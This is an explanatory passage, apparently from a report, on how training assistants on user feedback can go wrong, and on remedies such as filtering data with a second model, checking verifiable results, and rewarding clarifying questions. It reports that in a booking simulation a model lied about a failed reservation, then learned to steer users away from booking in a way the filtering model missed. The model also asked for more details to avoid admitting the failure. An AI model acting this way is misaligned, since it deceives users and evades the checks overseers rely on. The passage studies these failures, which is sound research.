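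Williams and colleagues tried to enforce principles by using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version following a written list of rules. This reduced harmful behavior in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the reservation but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to detect. Adding ordinary safety training data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

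When a task has a checkable result, developers can train an assistant on that result instead of on the user's reaction. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1-Zero model largely by checking whether its mathematical answers were correct and its programs passed tests. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Developers could similarly check an assistant's claim to have booked a flight against the booking tool's record. This would detect a false claim about the booking, but not the problem with remarking that New York is unpleasant at this time of year. Developers also have no correct answer to check against when a user asks about a quarrel with a sister.

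Clarifying questions can help when a request is ambiguous, but momentary ratings discourage them, because a rater who sees one question and one full answer will often prefer the answer. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi therefore rated each reply by the answers it led to in the next turn. On ambiguous factual questions, this improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 5% over ordinary ratings. Those questions had known answers under each interpretation, which makes them easier than requests for personal advice, and Zhao and colleagues point out that people often struggle to state their needs even when someone asks. Assistants can also ask questions for reasons other than finding out what the user wants. In the booking simulation, the model learned to ask for more details as one way to avoid admitting that the booking had failed.
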